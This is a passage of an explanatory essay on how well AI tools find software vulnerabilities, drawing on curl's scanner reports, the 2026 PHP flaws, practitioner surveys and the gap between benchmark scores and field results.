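The scanner's precision on these 45 reports is 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if any real problem counts. A vendor could honestly quote the higher figure and a sceptic the lower. The 11% is close to the 8% in the earlier example of a detector searching mostly sound code. But that detector's false reports flagged code with nothing wrong in it, while most of the scanner's flagged real bugs that it had wrongly called vulnerabilities.

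The one "completely wrong" report proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability it described, which is worrying for anyone who would let an agent repair code unsupervised.

Stenberg notes that 11% is below curl's average for 2026. With 45 reports, the true rate could be from about 4% to 24%, so the difference from 15% could easily be due to chance. The team had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which would lower any tool's score. In June, a Trail of Bits engineer spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI and produced 22 issues. When *Daniel's week* for June 12, 2026 appeared, the team had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability. These percentages don't support ranking the two efforts.

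Many of the scanner's findings were also problems no user had ever run into. Stenberg says AI often finds strange combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, and he may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. Eleven of the 41 real problems were still unfixed when he wrote. Some of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix.

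### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on most of the world's websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that outside researchers, including some at OpenAI, had found in audits. One could let a stranger run code on a server with default settings.

According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer had noticed the first signs of that flaw two years earlier, in 2024, while repairing something else that an outside audit had found. Nobody could show how to exploit it, every possible repair had drawbacks, and the security team could not agree on one, so work stalled repeatedly.

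The security firm Calif began its own audit on 30 July 2026, as part of an OpenAI programme for open-source software. Twelve days later, one of its researchers reported a way to take over a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. Fixing it then became the top priority, with several people working on it full time and eventually around the clock.

This is good evidence for Wang and colleagues' argument that defenders need working exploits to decide what to repair first. The maintainers already knew about the weakness, and in August they got proof that it mattered. ExploitGym measures an agent's ability to turn a suspicious crash into an attack, and that ability can evidently help maintainers.

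But we can't tell from the record how much credit AI deserves. Calif's researchers are experts, and nobody knows how long they would have needed without a model. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, the PHP Foundation's resident AI security engineer, said that the people the team works with use AI to improve their own work and still do their own thinking. He also checked several attack demonstrations circulating on social media and found that they worked only against a specially modified copy of PHP.

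The repair took far longer than the search, with 71 days between Calif's report and the release. Finding the flaw instantly would have shortened the 83 days from the start of the audit to the fix by only 14%. PHP's developers publish source code, which Linux distributors and others must package before most servers can use it. Dusch and his colleagues had to coordinate with these distributors, prepare fixes for versions that PHP no longer supported, and help firewall companies write temporary protections.

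Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Many administrators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the right package and how to tell whether it had installed.

Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. An analysis found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch. Counting the flaws found would make the audits look equally successful whether every server received the fix or only half did.

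By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no wave of break-ins. Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the warnings were exaggerated, but the rapid patching may have prevented such a wave. PHP fixed seven more critical flaws in November, and Arghire (2026) notes in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that one of the October repairs had been incomplete.

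The PHP team's ordinary workload looks much like curl's. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, the team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, according to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026). That is about one CVE for every seven closed reports, though the team also had a backlog, and several reports can lead to one CVE. Ruling out a crash that nobody can reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug. The team uses an OpenAI model to test whether a reported attack works and to group reports with the same cause, but a person makes every decision. The PHP Foundation has also hired a developer to work on problems that don't qualify as vulnerabilities but whose fixes would make PHP sturdier, according to *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (Barron, 2026).

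### What people say about the time they save

Asking professionals is easier than collecting records, and their answers tend to be more favourable to AI. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said in June 2026 that AI was finding flaws in government systems that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to find, as Witts (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*. This is an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI, and the report includes no measurement to compare it with, though he may well be right.

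Basque and colleagues surveyed 153 reverse engineers, and 93% said that AI was at least occasionally beneficial, but the experts in the same study's experiment made no significant gain. Such answers can be truthful and still differ from measurements. Suppose an analyst's assistant saves 20 minutes on each of nine alerts and then causes a four-hour search for an intruder who doesn't exist. The analyst has lost an hour overall but can truthfully say that the assistant usually saves time.

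The answer also depends on when someone asks. After the first day of AISI's exercise, having a model read the source code would have looked like the least demanding method, but two weeks later, the engineers who had checked the model's reports knew it was the most demanding.

AI sometimes saves time for people who report software flaws but adds work for those who receive the reports. Stenberg says that demonstrating a flaw used to be a complicated part of a researcher's work and now takes a prompt or two. This saves the researcher hours, but gives curl's maintainers another long report to read. Surveys of people who submit reports and people who receive them could therefore give opposite results, and both could be accurate.

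A survey report needs to state who answered and who paid for the survey. A vendor that surveys only its current customers will miss the companies that tried the product and cancelled. A question about "time saved" needs to specify whose time it covers and whether time spent checking the AI's work counts. Surveys are more useful for learning which tasks people give to AI and which results they trust, because people can answer those questions without imagining how a month of work would have gone without it.

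### Comparisons that nobody can make afterwards

Comparing curl's 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 with earlier years can't isolate the effect of AI, because the number of people searching also changed. AISLE says a blog post by Stenberg in May set off a wave of research on curl, and that the next release had a record 18 CVEs, six of which AISLE had found. Part of any such increase comes from more people searching. If ten times as many people search and find five times as many flaws, each person finds half as many on average.

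Curl no longer has a comparison group without AI either. Stenberg says that all of the hundreds of reports the project received in recent months involved AI to some extent. Researchers who want a baseline without AI will have to pay people to work without it.

Teams are also more likely to publish successes than failures. If 20 teams scan their systems and only the five that find something serious write about it, readers see only successes, although the real rate is one in four. Stenberg is an exception because he also publishes disappointing results. The UK government bodies reported the noise and cost of their searches along with the discoveries, but both also want to show that AI can help defenders, and neither gives enough figures for outsiders to check their results.

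Experts achieved most of the successes above. Calif and Trail of Bits are specialist security firms, and AISI specializes in testing AI models. A water company's two IT administrators might get much less from the same model because they could not tell a serious report from a harmless one. Or they might gain more than the experts did, because nobody was looking for flaws in their network before.

### Did a benchmark score predict any of this?

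None of these accounts includes a forecast based on a benchmark score and later checked against the result. AISI says the five-step attack on its platform used skills similar to those its cyber ranges assess. That observation is reasonable, but AISI made it afterwards, and it doesn't show that a model that scored higher on the ranges would have found more.

The closest thing to a test was a scan of curl by Claude Mythos Preview, which had been the leading model for security work. In May 2026, Stenberg (2026) reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the scan had found just one vulnerability. In a passage that bubbles.town reposted, he concluded that the excitement about the model had been mainly marketing, and that he saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools. Within weeks, other researchers found many more flaws in curl. A buyer who had relied on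 Mythos's benchmark scores would have expected it to miss fewer flaws.

However, this is weak evidence against the scores. Stenberg did not run the scan himself, and it might have found more with a different scaffold or a larger budget. Earlier tools had already prompted hundreds of fixes, so Mythos was searching unusually clean code. Many people searched curl afterward with various tools, so comparing their results with those of a single scan is not fair.

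A company's benchmark score can also be hard to compare with its field results. In *Why Real-World Testing Makes Agentic Pentesting Smarter Over Time*, Willis of HackerOne reports that the company's testing agents achieved 88% accuracy on benchmarks. HackerOne also ran them on more than 100 real web applications but gives no accuracy figure for those. Customer feedback led it to cover three more classes of flaw, including one that lets users open other people's records. Cobalt's web tests often find such access-control flaws, so an agent could have scored high on benchmarks while missing a large part of the job.

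Of the 81 vulnerabilities curl confirmed in 2026, Stenberg attributes only 14 (17%) to mistakes that a memory-safe programming language would most likely have prevented. CyberGym covers mainly such memory errors, so an agent's score on it is weak evidence of its skill at finding most of curl's flaws. The score might be more informative for PHP, because the PHP flaws did involve memory errors.

Researchers could test the prediction by giving several agents with different benchmark scores the same budget and the same versions of ten open-source projects. Maintainers would judge the reports without knowing which agent had written them. The correlation between benchmark scores and vulnerabilities confirmed per hour of the maintainers' time would have to be above about 0.7 with eight agents, or about 0.45 with 20, to be statistically significant by the usual test.

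Willing maintainers would be hard to find. If eight agents each sent curl 45 reports, as Anthropic's scanner did, the team would have 360 to judge, which would take about a year at one a day. Some would be duplicates, but the researchers would still need to pay for a lot of expert time, which would probably cost far more than the tokens.
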